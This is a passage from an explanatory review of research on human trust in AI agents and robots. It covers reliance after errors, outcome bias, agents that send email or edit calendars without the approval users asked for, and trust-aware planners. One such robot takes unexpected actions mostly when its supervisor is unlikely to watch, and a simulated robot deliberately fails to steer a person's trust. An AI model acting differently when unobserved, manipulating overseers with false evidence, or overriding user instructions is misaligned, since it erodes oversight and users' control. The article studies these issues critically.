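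This is probably because people treat failure at an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), one participant who had seen a robot fail to get around a stationary object concluded that it couldn't follow a moving one. The same kind of inference about a person would usually be sound, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

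The inference works less well for current AI, which can summarise long documents and still get a reworded riddle wrong. Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether it makes people less willing to use AI. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

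| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings per attempt at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | 45¢ |
| 3 | 24¢ | 35¢ |
| 5 | 21¢ | 25¢ |

The last column is calculated from the success rate. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time wins an average of 45 cents per attempt. More errors lowered the bids by only about 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People undervalued the best tool most. However, they had to write their own instructions for it, so a low bid could reflect doubts about themselves as well as the tool.

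Participants bid about the same after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) as after errors on complex ones (25 cents), and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger gap because, in earlier experiments, people gave lower estimates of a model's accuracy when it made errors on easy tasks. Participants in this study did lower their expectations of AI slightly more after errors on simple diagrams.

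In an exploratory analysis, the difficulty of the errors did affect one group, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In that group, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Perhaps people who follow AI have learned that it can fail at easy tasks, and no longer take such a failure as a sign that it performs badly on others.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trust depends on how clearly people can see where a tool fails. A calculator has an even stranger mix of abilities than a chatbot, but people don't mind because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns of error were easy to spot.

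The measure of reliance may also have hidden an effect. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less on those and more on complex ones. If participants did this, the two changes would partly cancel in an average over all eight diagrams. Such an experiment could show no overall loss of trust because people had learned well where the tool fails.

Errors on difficult tasks also reduce trust. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (April 2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. Its ratings were around 95 when it found everyone, but fell to around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. The difficulty of the task seems to only partly excuse a miss that could kill someone.

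How sensible an error looks may matter as much as how easy the task was. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (March 2026) compared three types of failure. In a slip, the robot has the right plan but bungles the movement; in a lapse, it leaves out a step; and in a mistake, it smoothly carries out the wrong plan. Slips and lapses lowered the robot's perceived reliability more than mistakes did. Among mistakes, people judged a robot more harshly for putting a stapler in the bin than for putting a thermos there. The study suggests that this may be because a thermos, like a bottle, is something people drink from. Later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after each type of failure.

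### Bad decisions and bad luck

A system can decide well and still get a bad result. Suppose a navigation app offers a driver a route with an 80% chance of saving 20 minutes and a 20% chance of losing 20. The route saves 12 minutes on average, so it is a good bet. But a lorry overturns ahead of her and she arrives 20 minutes late. If she concludes that the app chose badly, she is showing outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what anyone could have known when making it. Baron and Hershey showed this bias in 1988 for decisions made by people. Their participants rated the same medical decision, with the same known risks, as worse when the patient died.

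However, the driver may be right to trust the app less, because she sees the traffic jam and not the odds. Suppose a careful app's routes work out 80% of the time and a careless app's 40%, and she starts out 75% sure that hers is careful. Bad routes are three times as common with a careless app, so by Bayes' rule one bad route justifies lowering her confidence to 50%, even if it was just unlucky. One good route would have raised it only to 86%.

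If the app had shown her odds that she could verify, she would have learned nothing new about its judgement from the jam, and any loss of trust would have been outcome bias. She can also guard against that bias by waiting to judge the app until she has taken more trips. Over 20 trips, a careful app should get about 16 right and a careless one about eight, a difference large enough that she can usually tell them apart despite luck.

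Most experiments on trust score the system only as right or wrong, so their results can't be used to separate bias from reasonable caution. The MBA task in *Algorithm Aversion* shows how much chance can be involved. The model's forecasts correlated with the students' success at 0.53, so they accounted for only about 28% of the variation. The forecasts that people watched missed by 23 percentiles on average, while answering "50th percentile" every time would have missed by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. Much of each miss probably came from things that no application form could reveal, such as who later got a good boss.

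Luck can't account for all of the aversion, though. In the airline task, where the correlation was 0.92 and chance played a much smaller part, people still became less willing to bet on the model after watching it. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't vary the quality of a forecast separately from its result, so we can't tell from their studies how people would treat a sound forecast that happened to be wrong.

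The betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues comes a little closer to testing for outcome bias. Bets fell when the AI stated very low confidence, even though its answers were right, so people were evidently paying attention to more than the result. A direct test would show participants the true odds, then show some of them a system whose sound decisions fail and others a system whose reckless decisions succeed. If the reckless system earned more trust, that would be hard to explain by anything but outcome bias.

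### Poor performance and overstepped authority

A system can lose trust even when it does its job well. A driver who told her app to avoid toll roads might be annoyed if it takes her on one, even if she arrives early. Models that count successes and failures would record the trip as a success and predict that her trust would rise. Researchers separate competence violations, where a system performs badly, from integrity violations, where it breaks a rule, a promise or a limit. The distinction also affects which kind of apology works.

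Pochampally, An and Chen (July 2026) looked at this problem in *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used it for five everyday tasks, in the same order, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task they rated it from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including these three:

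| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this in their written comments, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when people are sorry that an agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though they accept that it did the work competently.

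Trust was significantly lower for the email than for finding the deadline, comparing the internships or checking the assignment, even though the researchers had designed the assignment task to have the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. The email reached someone else and nobody could take it back. High stakes alone evidently didn't make students demand a say, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to tell whether the email's permanence, its audience or something else did.

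It is less clear that overstepping authority caused the fall in trust. The email also had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70, so some of the lost trust may have been due to ordinary poor performance. The students' instructions were to use the agent to write *and send* an email. One admitted telling it to send the message, but argued that it should have stopped for a review anyway. The agent broke an unspoken expectation that it would check before doing something permanent. That is a failing in an assistant, but a less serious one than ignoring an explicit instruction.

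The schedule task is a clearer case of an agent doing more than people asked, and it reduced trust little, if at all. The agent saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students expressed surprise. Average trust for that task was still 3.85, about the same as for tasks where no such overreach stood out. An unrequested file is easy to delete, so people may object to an agent exceeding its authority mainly when they can't undo the result.

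The evidence for regret comes from written answers, since none of the seven ratings measured it. After each task, students described its most confusing or risky aspect, a question that invites complaints. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation, so they noticed the same problem, but their answers don't show how strongly they felt about it or whether they would use the agent less. The group was also small and technically skilled. The study didn't test a version of the agent that asked before sending, so it can't separate the effect of the missing preview from the effect of the task.

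None of the students ruled out using the agent again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen asked for better previews, and thirteen asked for stronger confirmation prompts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), a survey about AI agents that violate their users' expectations, includes a more direct question about how likely people are to delegate similar tasks again.

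After an agent writes a bad email, a run of good ones is evidence that it has improved. But if it sent an email without permission, even a good one, the quality of its later emails doesn't show whether it has learned to ask. For that, the user needs to see it stop and ask when it could have acted alone.

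## Why can a less efficient but expected action keep trust better than the optimal one?

An AI agent that shows its user an email before sending it is slower than one that sends it immediately. If the email was already fine, the delay gains nothing according to the agent's model of the task. But the user can't see that model. She judges the agent by how she thinks the job should be done, and by that standard the slower agent did it properly.

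*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from driving. A self-driving car may change lanes with sharp, calculated moves because it senses and steers better than a person. A passenger who assumes that the car drives about as well as she does will think it reckless. She will remember a near miss where the car recorded a successful lane change, so a model like Guo and Yang's would have to use her count of successes and failures rather than the car's.

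The same reasoning explains why an inefficient action can build trust. If the car moves over gradually, the passenger sees competent driving. She doesn't rate it lower for the lost seconds because she doesn't know it could have gone faster.

### How far is a plan from what people expect?

Researchers in AI planning, the field that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, turn this into a score:

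EX(π) = −δ(πᴱ, π)

Here π is the plan the system chose, πᴱ is the plan the observer expected, and δ is the distance between them. A score of 0 means the system did exactly what the observer expected, and the score falls as the distance grows.

The hard part is choosing how to measure the distance between the chosen plan and the expected one. One option is to use how much worse the chosen plan is according to the observer's model. If a driver thinks that zigzagging through back streets takes six minutes longer than the main road, the zigzag scores −6, even if it actually saves four minutes.

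Another option is to compare the steps. Kulkarni and colleagues' "action distance" is 1 minus the share of actions the two plans have in common. If the observer expects actions A, B and C and the system does A, B and D, the plans share two actions out of four, so the distance is 0.5. This measure ignores order. A car that signals before changing lanes performs the same actions as one that signals afterwards, so the action distance is zero, even though only the first looks right. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added two more distances, one for the situations a plan passes through and one for how each step makes the next possible. They then fitted a combination of all three to the judgements of 20 licensed drivers, who had marked each action in a set of simulated drives as explicable or not.

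A planner that used this combined measure produced more explicable driving. On 13 new problems, ten people rated its plans above the optimal ones every time. Its plans were less efficient than the optimal ones in seven problems and equally efficient in the other six, so meeting expectations doesn't always reduce efficiency. Signalling first, for example, takes no longer than signalling last, but a planner that doesn't account for the observer would not favor either order.

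Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a delivery robot that could save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. Observers gave higher scores to plans with separate trips, which was reasonable because the cup might tip over onto the device. An observer may know about a risk that the system's model leaves out. In both experiments, people rated whether the actions made sense, so the results don't directly show that they trusted the system more.

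### Acting as expected or explaining

A system whose best plan looks wrong can do what the person expects, at some extra cost, or it can follow its own plan and explain why. Chakrabroti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two. Their system looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

number of facts to explain + α × extra cost of the plan

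The weight α sets how much the system minds doing extra work compared with explaining.

Their example is a search robot whose human commander thinks a path is clear when rubble has blocked it. The robot can clear the rubble and go the way the commander expects, or take a more efficient route and tell the commander more about what has changed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the expected route takes 10 more units of effort and requires explaining one fact, while the most efficient route requires explaining four. If α is the weight given to each unit of extra effort, the totals are 1 + 10α and 4. The robot should therefore take the expected route when α is below 0.3, and take the efficient route and explain all four facts when α is above 0.3.

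Explaining an unexpected plan and following the expected one can both fail. Explanations take attention that a person may not have to spare in an emergency, and sometimes there is no way to send them. The expected plan may be impossible or far too inefficient, for instance because it violates a safety constraint the person doesn't know about. Following it also leaves the person's mistake uncorrected. A commander who sees the robot arrive by the usual path still doesn't know about the rubble and will expect the same path tomorrow.

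*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes explicable planning as a similar trade-off, between a plan's efficiency and how closely it matches the plan the person expects. These formulas treat each task separately, so they don't measure whether extra work on one task is worth doing to make the person less likely to interfere with later ones.

### Planning around a supervisor's trust

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, built a model to answer that question for a robot that works repeatedly for the same supervisor. Trust has a fixed number of levels, each with its own task. Before each task, the supervisor decides whether to watch the robot or do something else, and the less she trusts it, the more likely she is to watch. The robot then chooses between the expected plan and the optimal one. (The full model also has a compromise between the two, which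 the researchers left out of their tests.)

Her trust changes as follows:

1. If the robot follows the expected plan, her trust rises by one level.
2. If it follows an unexpected plan while she isn't watching, her trust also rises by one level, because all she learns is that the robot reached its goal.
3. If it follows an unexpected plan while she is watching, her trust either stays where it is or falls by one level. The stranger the plan, the more likely it is to fall.

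The cost of an unexpected plan also depends on whether she is watching. If she isn't, it is just the cost of carrying out the plan. If she is, in the model she stops the robot at some point, so the cost is that of the steps already taken plus a penalty for the unfinished task.

A person's reaction to an unexpected action can change which plan is fastest, even before counting any loss of trust. Suppose a navigation app chooses back streets that take 26 minutes over a main road that takes 30, because its model leaves out the driver's reaction. If she notices the odd route, she will switch the app off and lose 10 minutes finding her own way. When the chance that she notices is above 40%, the main road is quicker on average.

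Zahedi and colleagues applied the model to a simulated Mars rover working for an astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples at the same time, but the astronaut thinks it has to empty its store before picking up another sample, so the plans she expects include unnecessary steps. Her trust could be 0, 0.26, 0.51 or 0.76, and the chance that she watched the rover was 1 minus that value. The researchers assumed that her trust always fell if she saw the optimal plan.

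| Trust | Chance that she watches | Effect of the optimal plan on trust | Rover's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Stays at the bottom | Expected plan |
| 0.26 | 74% | Rises 26% of the time, falls 74% | Expected plan |
| 0.51 | 49% | Rises 51% of the time, falls 49% | Expected plan |
| 0.76 | 24% | Stays at the top 76% of the time, falls 24% | Optimal plan |

The optimal plan raises trust with probability 0.51, when the astronaut isn't watching, and lowers it with probability 0.49, when she is. The expected plan always raises trust. The rover therefore does best to follow the expected plan on the three lower levels and use optimal plans only on the top one, where she seldom watches.

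Starting from the lowest level of trust, this policy has a value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always acting as expected. (The value is minus the total expected cost, with later costs counting for less.) The policy follows the expected plans at the start for the sake of later gains, and its long-run cost is less than half that of always acting as expected.

Under this policy, however, the astronaut stops the rover on 24% of tasks at the top trust level. Each time, her trust drops one level, and one expected plan restores it. In the long run, the rover performs about 81% of its tasks at the top level, and she stops it on about 19% of all tasks. Someone who had to stop a robot on nearly one task in five seems unlikely to keep returning to full trust after a single ordinary task.

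The model allows this because its gains and losses are the same size. If losses were larger, as in Yang and colleagues' memory test, the gamble at 0.51 would be clearly bad instead of roughly even, and acting as expected would be worth more than the model implies.

The model also assumes that the robot has correct information about how much the supervisor trusts it and what she expects, as well as a correct model of the task. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the task model may be wrong. They suggest that a robot uncertain about its model should account for the risk of failing while nobody is watching, so that it doesn't aim for complete trust that it may not deserve.

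### What happened when people supervised the robot

To test their approach, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people at their university, nearly all of them students in computing and engineering. Each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds as it crossed a grid map to reach a point or fetch coffee. In each round they could either watch the robot, using a button to stop it if they chose, or label images for an extra 100 points. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed, and gained 50 if they stopped it when it seemed to be going wrong.

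The participants had a different map from the robot's and had instructions to expect the shortest route. In three of the four tasks, the robot's optimal route was impossible on the participants' map. It would have looked like a plain mistake to them, which is a stronger reason to distrust the robot than a route that was merely odd.

After each round, participants answered Muir's four questions about trust, and their score determined the robot's next task. One group had a trust-aware robot, which followed the expected plan when trust was in the lower half of the scale and the optimal plan when it was in the upper half. The model produced this policy under most of the settings the researchers tried. For the other groups, the robot always followed the expected plan, always followed the optimal plan, or picked one at random.

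| Robot's behaviour | People recruited | People analysed | Trust in the final round (0–1) | Trust between rounds 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | Rose |
| Always expected | 18 | 10 | Shown only in a graph | Rose |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | No significant change |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | No significant change |

(The numbers analysed are worked out from the reported test statistics.)

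People ended up trusting the trust-aware robot almost twice as much as the one that always followed its optimal plan. However, trust in the always-optimal robot started low and stayed low, without falling significantly over the ten rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expected actions build trust than that unexpected ones erode it.

The study also supports the link between trust and monitoring. Using data from the other three groups, the researchers estimated that people watched the robot 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust, then 64%, 52% and 23% as trust rose. Except at the lowest level, these figures are close to those in the rover example.

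### How much weight the experiment can bear

The researchers excluded 27 of the 79 participants because they had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer and so had seen too little of its behaviour. But people who trust a robot watch it less, so this probably excluded some of the most trusting participants. It also affected the groups unequally, removing 8 of the 18 people with the always-expected robot and 6 of the 24 with the trust-aware one. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but excluding people for what they did during the experiment can undo that.

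The main tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. The final-round difference in trust between the trust-aware and random robots had a one-tailed p of 0.032. A two-tailed test would give about 0.064, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A separate test found that trust grew more with the trust-aware robot than with the random one (p = 0.039). The difference in final trust between the trust-aware and always-optimal robots was much larger and would be significant in either kind of test, but the difference in trust growth between them wasn't significant (p = 0.096) until the researchers removed a possible outlier.

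Zahedi and colleagues found no significant difference in trust growth between the trust-aware and always-expected robots (p = 0.149). They take this as a sign that their method builds trust about as well and much more efficiently. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only 28 people. Trust grew by 1.59 standard deviations with the always-expected robot and 0.84 with the trust-aware one, and the researchers say that it rose faster when the robot always acted as expected.

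The paper's cost figures contain an error. The average total cost was 3,170.20 for the always-expected robot (standard deviation 4,044.63) and 155.97 for the trust-aware one (standard deviation 41.18). The paper reports a t of 9.63 for this difference (t compares a difference with its uncertainty), and the published conference version prints the same figures. But these means and standard deviations give a t of only about 3.2, or 2.4 without assuming that the groups vary equally.

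The mistake is probably in the larger standard deviation, 4,044.63. Given the published plan costs, nobody's total could go much above 5,000, so ten totals averaging 3,170 can't have a standard deviation above about 2,500. Dividing 4,044.63 by three gives a possible value and a t of 9.63. In any case, the always-expected robot had significantly higher total plan costs.

A bigger problem is where the difference in cost came from:

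| Task | Trust level at which people got it | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | Second | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | Third | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | Highest | 500 | 19 |

The expected plan in task 4 cost 26 times as much as the optimal one because the robot had to get through rubble that the participants' map didn't show. People got this task only when they trusted the robot most, so the robot that always followed the expected plan incurred this cost whenever it won their trust. Ten rounds of the expected plan in task 3 would have cost 170, not far above the trust-aware robot's average of 156. The size of the saving is therefore due more to task 4 than to expected actions in general.

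The written results compare the trust-aware robot's cost with that of the always-expected and random robots, but not with that of the always-optimal robot, which might well have cost less. Ten optimal plans cost at most 190, and about 60 if trust stayed on the lower two levels, as the average trust of 0.385 suggests. The measure of cost counted the robot's actions and the time people spent watching, but not the points they lost when they stopped it. So the study shows that a robot can earn more trust than an always-optimal one while costing much less than an always-expected one, but not that the trust-aware robot was the most efficient of the four.

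### Being predictable without being a pushover

Later robot studies also link predictability with trust. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) showed 322 people pictures of a robot heading for its charging station, and varied how predictable, legible and well explained its behaviour was. Predictability affected people's trust in the robot's performance but not their moral trust in it. This fits the idea that people read an unexpected action as a sign of incompetence, at least when the action isn't forbidden.

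A predictable system can also lose influence over other people. If a self-driving car always gives way, other drivers learn that they don't need to let it in. Some controllers make the car behave unpredictably so that drivers don't get used to taking advantage of it, but this can make the car seem erratic.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tried to avoid both problems for cars that merge repeatedly in front of the same driver. Their controller keeps an estimate of how assertive the driver thinks the car is. It scores possible moves using a weight β, which runs from 0 (only trust matters) to 1 (only influence matters), and rejects moves that would spoil the merge. In a user study, it performed about as well as the deliberately unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more.

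An expected action can therefore be an assertive one. For example, a driver can learn to expect a particular car to merge firmly. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, the expected action was always the less efficient one, but that was because of the maps used. When people's expectations come from watching the system, an efficient action can become the expected one.

### Do AI assistants face the same problem?

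People often have a poor idea of how their AI assistant works, so its actions can easily look wrong to them. In a user study described in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to make slides, and it repeatedly asked them to sign in to Google Slides. The request was sensible because Operator needed an outside program. But one participant thought Operator could make the slides itself and expected to see an outline and some designs first, so being asked to sign in was baffling.

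According to the same study, agents can reduce trust when a task depends on personal taste and they go ahead without confirming what the user wants. Choosing a hotel room is one such task, because the user may not know she cares about the view until someone asks. These findings come from watching and interviewing users without a comparison group, so they suggest a cause but don't test it.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its study, 30 students and professionals read accounts of a simulated week with an AI assistant and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant's work was always correct, but the accounts varied in whether it asked for approval or went ahead, and in whether that matched what the user had requested.

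In one account, a user learning a language tells her assistant to always get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a 15-minute session without asking and then tells her. The slot was free, and she can delete the entry at any time.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the assistant went from following such requests to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to following them. In the accounts where it followed the request, then ignored it, then followed it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. People rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71 out of 5), so they accepted it while still holding the earlier lapse against the assistant.

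These drops in trust came from small procedural errors that were easy to undo. Yet in Pochampally and colleagues' study, an agent that saved a schedule to a student's folder without asking seemed to lose little trust. The difference may be that those students hadn't told the agent to ask, whereas the language learner had twice told the assistant to. Users may excuse an assistant for overstepping if the action can be undone, unless it breaks an explicit instruction.

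Oh and colleagues also asked people to choose between two assistants. One did complete work but did not handle it as the user had requested, while the other followed the request but left something out, such as the translation of one phrase. When the user had asked to approve actions first, people chose the assistant with incomplete work in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead by itself, they chose the one with incomplete work in only 15.0%, and usually preferred the assistant that did complete work but asked for approval unnecessarily.

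So people would give up some quality to keep an assistant from acting without approval, but not to avoid a needless question. This is the best evidence that people can prefer a slower action to a more efficient one from an AI assistant. It also suggests that an assistant should lean toward asking when it isn't sure what the user wants, because an unwanted question seems to bother people less than an unwanted action.

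However, these participants had nothing at stake because they were reading about somebody else's assistant. Most had used AI agents before, and the survey reminded them of the user's request before they rated the assistant. More importantly, the assistant that acted without approval was disobeying an instruction as well as doing something unexpected, so the study can't show how much trust an assistant loses through surprise alone. To test this, researchers could let an assistant act without approval, have it reach the same good result by either a familiar or an unfamiliar method, and compare how often people then let it work alone.

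Current AI agents seem to have trouble judging how much a user wants them to do alone. Oh and colleagues tested nine AI models with simulated users who differed in this preference. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time. The agents did better with users who wanted to review their work than with users who wanted them to get on with it, so their mistakes tended to be the less harmful kind, checking in when the user wanted them to continue.

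Developers who rely on AI models to stand in for users might also conclude that an agent is earning trust when real users are losing trust in it. When AI models rated their trust in the agents, their ratings mostly followed the quality of the work and depended little on whether the agent had acted without approval.

### Advice for designers

Some researchers already recommend simple, expected behaviour, though their advice doesn't show how users respond to it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) advises that a robot's movements should become more predictable as its uncertainty grows. In conditions its designers haven't tested, the robot should fall back on something simple that people will recognise, and if its movements can't show what it is about to do, it should give way or ask. The reasoning is similar to negativity bias, since one unexplained lunge may outweigh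 many normal trials.

Zahedi and colleagues' robot acts as expected when its supervisor's trust is low, and takes more surprising actions once she has stopped watching. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* instead recommends that even a robot people trust completely should return to simple, familiar behaviour when it becomes unsure of its surroundings. That seems safer, because a supervisor who trusts the robot completely is also the least likely to be watching when the robot's model of the task is wrong.

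The same distinction applies to any rule a developer writes for an AI assistant, such as asking before deleting files or keeping to the usual way of doing a task. Such a rule can protect users from the assistant's mistakes whether or not it affects their trust. It can also change what users expect if they know about it. But showing that it preserves trust would require comparing users of assistants that follow the rule with users of assistants that don't.

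## Should a system choose its actions in order to manage a person's trust?

In the model by Zahedi and colleagues, the robot is given its tasks and decides only how to carry them out. A robot that could also choose the order of its tasks might start with one that its supervisor would happily leave to it. It might even fail on purpose at something unimportant so that she watches more closely later. Both choices would change her trust, but the deliberate failure would do so by giving her false evidence.

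In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018, extended in 2019), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues studied both ideas with a robot arm that clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and a person either lets it continue or moves the object by hand. In one of their studies, people new to the robot stopped it from moving the glass because they feared the glass would break, although the robot could handle every object.

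### Planning around hidden trust

The robot can't see how much a person trusts it, so Chen and colleagues treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a method for planning a series of actions when something important is hidden and the planner has to infer it from its effects. Here the hidden variable is trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot works in a loop:

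1. It starts with a probability for each level of trust.
2. It reaches for an object, and the person either steps in or doesn't.
3. It updates the probabilities, since people who trust it less are more likely to step in.
4. It adjusts them again for the effect of what the person has just seen.
5. It picks the next object by the expected reward over the whole rest of the task, including any benefit from a change in trust.

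Suppose (with invented numbers) that a person is equally likely to have high or low trust at first. Suppose also that people with low trust stop the robot at the glass 80% of the time, and people with high trust stop it 20% of the time. If the person lets the robot carry on, the probability that she has high trust rises from 50% to 80%.

Step 4 uses a simple rule:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random noise

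Each combination of object and outcome (success, failure or intervention) has its own α and β. If α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 for a success, trust rises from 4 to 4.6, or from 6 to 6.2. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.3 for a failure, trust falls from 4 to 3.1, or from 6 to 4.5. These numbers are also invented, but they follow the pattern that Chen and colleagues found. The more people trusted the robot, the more a failure lowered their trust and the less a success raised it. The data came from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and answered Muir's four questions after each object.

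When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly. This can make distrust hard to reduce, because someone who always takes the glass away never sees the robot move it safely.

### When it pays to leave the robot alone

Participants knew how many points each outcome was worth. Stepping in always scored 0.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Leaving it alone pays if its chance of success is above | Modelled chance of leaving it alone if sure it will fail | Modelled chance if sure it will succeed |
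|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 2/3 | 2% | 88% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 3/4 | Almost 0% | 95% |

The thresholds come from comparing the average result of leaving the robot alone with the certain 0 from stepping in. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the average for leaving it alone with the can is 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4, which is above zero when p is above 2/3. For the glass, the average is 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9, which is above zero when p is above 3/4. For a bottle, the average is p, which is never below zero, so there is never a reason to step in.

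Chen and colleagues assumed that people make this comparison imprecisely, using their own estimate of the robot's chance of success, which rises with trust. If a person expects x points from leaving the robot alone, the probability that she does so in the model is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The last two columns of the table come from this formula. The formula looks too crude for the bottles, since it predicts that someone who is certain the robot will succeed still stops it 27% of the time.

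As the table shows, a bottle is a good object for the robot to start with. People have little reason to stop the robot even if they distrust it, so they get to see it work.

### Bottles first

Chen and colleagues tested the plan with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with the real arm. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The other robot planned its actions as if trust doesn't affect whether people step in, and it took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lost points.

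| Result for the trust-aware robot | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Improvement in team reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| p-value for team reward | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Each in-person group had ten people, so a 71% reduction can only mean that seven people stopped the robot from moving the glass in one group and two did in the other. That difference raises the average score for the glass alone from 0.9 to 2.4 out of 3.

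The two robots produced no significant difference in average trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones. When the robot started with the glass, people who let it move the glass gained a lot of trust, which made up for those who stopped it. The trust-aware robot therefore seems to have done better because of when people trusted it. By the time it reached for the glass, they could have watched it move four other objects, while the other robot started with the glass.

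In the 2019 version, Chen and colleagues gave early successes more weight in the model. The new plan moves the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with it raises trust more than a later one. They estimated the weights from the in-person participants and didn't test the plan on anyone new.

### How much did the trust model add?

The experiments support saving the most fragile object for last, but they don't show that a robot needs to model trust to do so. Chen and colleagues compared the trust-aware planner with a weak baseline, which assumed that people's interventions don't depend on the order of the objects. Under that assumption, every order would have scored the same, except that the planner discounted each later step by 1%. That discount was enough to make it move the glass first, when people were most likely to intervene. Chen and colleagues didn't test a fixed rule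 of moving the most fragile object last, which might have done just as well as the trust-aware planner.

People had also been at the task longer when the later objects came up. Some may have left the glass to the robot because they had grown tired of deciding by the fifth object. An experiment could check this by having people do an unrelated task before a robot they have never seen reaches for the glass.

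Including trust in the model of people's behaviour improved its fit to the data only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which values closer to zero are better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The model with trust also had at least three more adjustable parameters. Under Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter must improve the log-likelihood by 1 to be worth including, so the improvement of about 3 is roughly the minimum needed to justify them.

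Starting with easy tasks also has a risk that this experiment couldn't reveal, because the robot never failed. Success with bottles is poor evidence that a robot can handle a glass. Suppose a robot never drops a bottle but breaks a third of the glasses it touches, so that leaving it alone with a glass loses 1 point on average. If the share of people who did so rose from three in ten at the start to eight in ten after watching it move bottles, as in the in-person groups, the average loss on the glass would grow from 0.3 points to 0.8. Starting with easy tasks would then create overtrust instead of correcting undertrust as it did in the experiment.

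### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot handle the glass alone loses 7.8 points on average, so people ought to step in. When the robot could choose only the order of its actions, the best plan, which needed no deception, was to reach for the glass first, while trust was low and people were most likely to take the glass away.

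The researchers then let the simulated robot fail on purpose, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan now started with the can, to test the person's trust. If she took the can away, her trust was already low, and the robot went on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she let the robot move the can, her trust was probably too high, so the robot deliberately dropped bottles before reaching for the glass, to make her more likely to stop it.

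The cut in the bottle reward makes dropping all three bottles much easier to justify. At the lower value, dropping them gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original value, it gives up as many as 3 points, so it would have to make her 38 percentage points more likely to take it.

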